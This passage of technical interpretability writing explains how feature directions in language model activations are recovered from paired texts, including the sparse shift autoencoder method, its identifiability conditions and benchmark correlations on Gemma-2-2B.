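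In Karlekar and colleagues' experiment, the difference in means classified only 6 percent of subjects correctly when the link between number and clause was reversed. Yet changing activations along that direction made the wrong verb form about three times as likely as the right one, so the direction did contain information about number. CARE's directions measured number far better in that test, but steering with them did not reverse the model's preference. A researcher should therefore test a direction separately for measurement and for steering.

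### Pairs of texts

Researchers can also choose the texts. Take two texts with activations x and x′. Under linear mixing,

$$x'-x=A(s'-s),$$

so every feature with the same value in both texts drops out. If the texts differed in only one feature, the difference would be that feature's direction. Such pairs are hard to write, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) notes. That study used 27 of them.

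In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) allow each pair of texts to differ in several unknown ways. In their example, a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, colour and texture but not in shape or object. A sparse shift autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the two texts' activations from as few changes as possible.

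They prove that this recovers the directions, up to order and scale, under four main conditions:

1. The mixing is linear.
2. The directions of the features that ever change within a pair are linearly independent. There can be no more of these features than dimensions, but the model may represent any number of others.
3. For any two of these features, some pairs change the first without the second.
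4. When several features change together, the sizes of their changes vary continuously.

The proof allows the features to be statistically dependent. It can use sparsity instead of independence because any mixture of the true features would need more changes, on average, to explain the same pairs.

The fourth condition excludes on-off features, and sport and football show why it is needed. One description of the texts uses the features sport and football, and another uses football and other sports. A football text and a cooking text differ in both features under the first description, but only in football under the second. A football text and a tennis text differ only in football under the first, but in both features under the second. The sparsest description therefore depends on which pairs are more common. If football and other sports each make up 5 percent of the texts, random pairing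 matches a football text with a non-sport text 18 times as often as with a text about another sport. The method would then favour the second description, a and a + b, as ICA and SAEs do. A researcher who mostly paired texts about different sports would get the first, a and b.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the correlation between the learned values and the known properties, where 1 is perfect. The linear probe is a classifier trained on labels, which the other two methods did not use.

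| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with two correlated properties | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The large advantage over the public SAE appeared with correlated properties, where the theory predicts it, but that dataset consists of simple word pairs. The advantage was smaller on the four realistic datasets, and for refusal it was within the margin of error. The linear probe did better on all four, so it is the better choice when reliable labels already exist. Pairs are more useful for properties that nobody has labelled.
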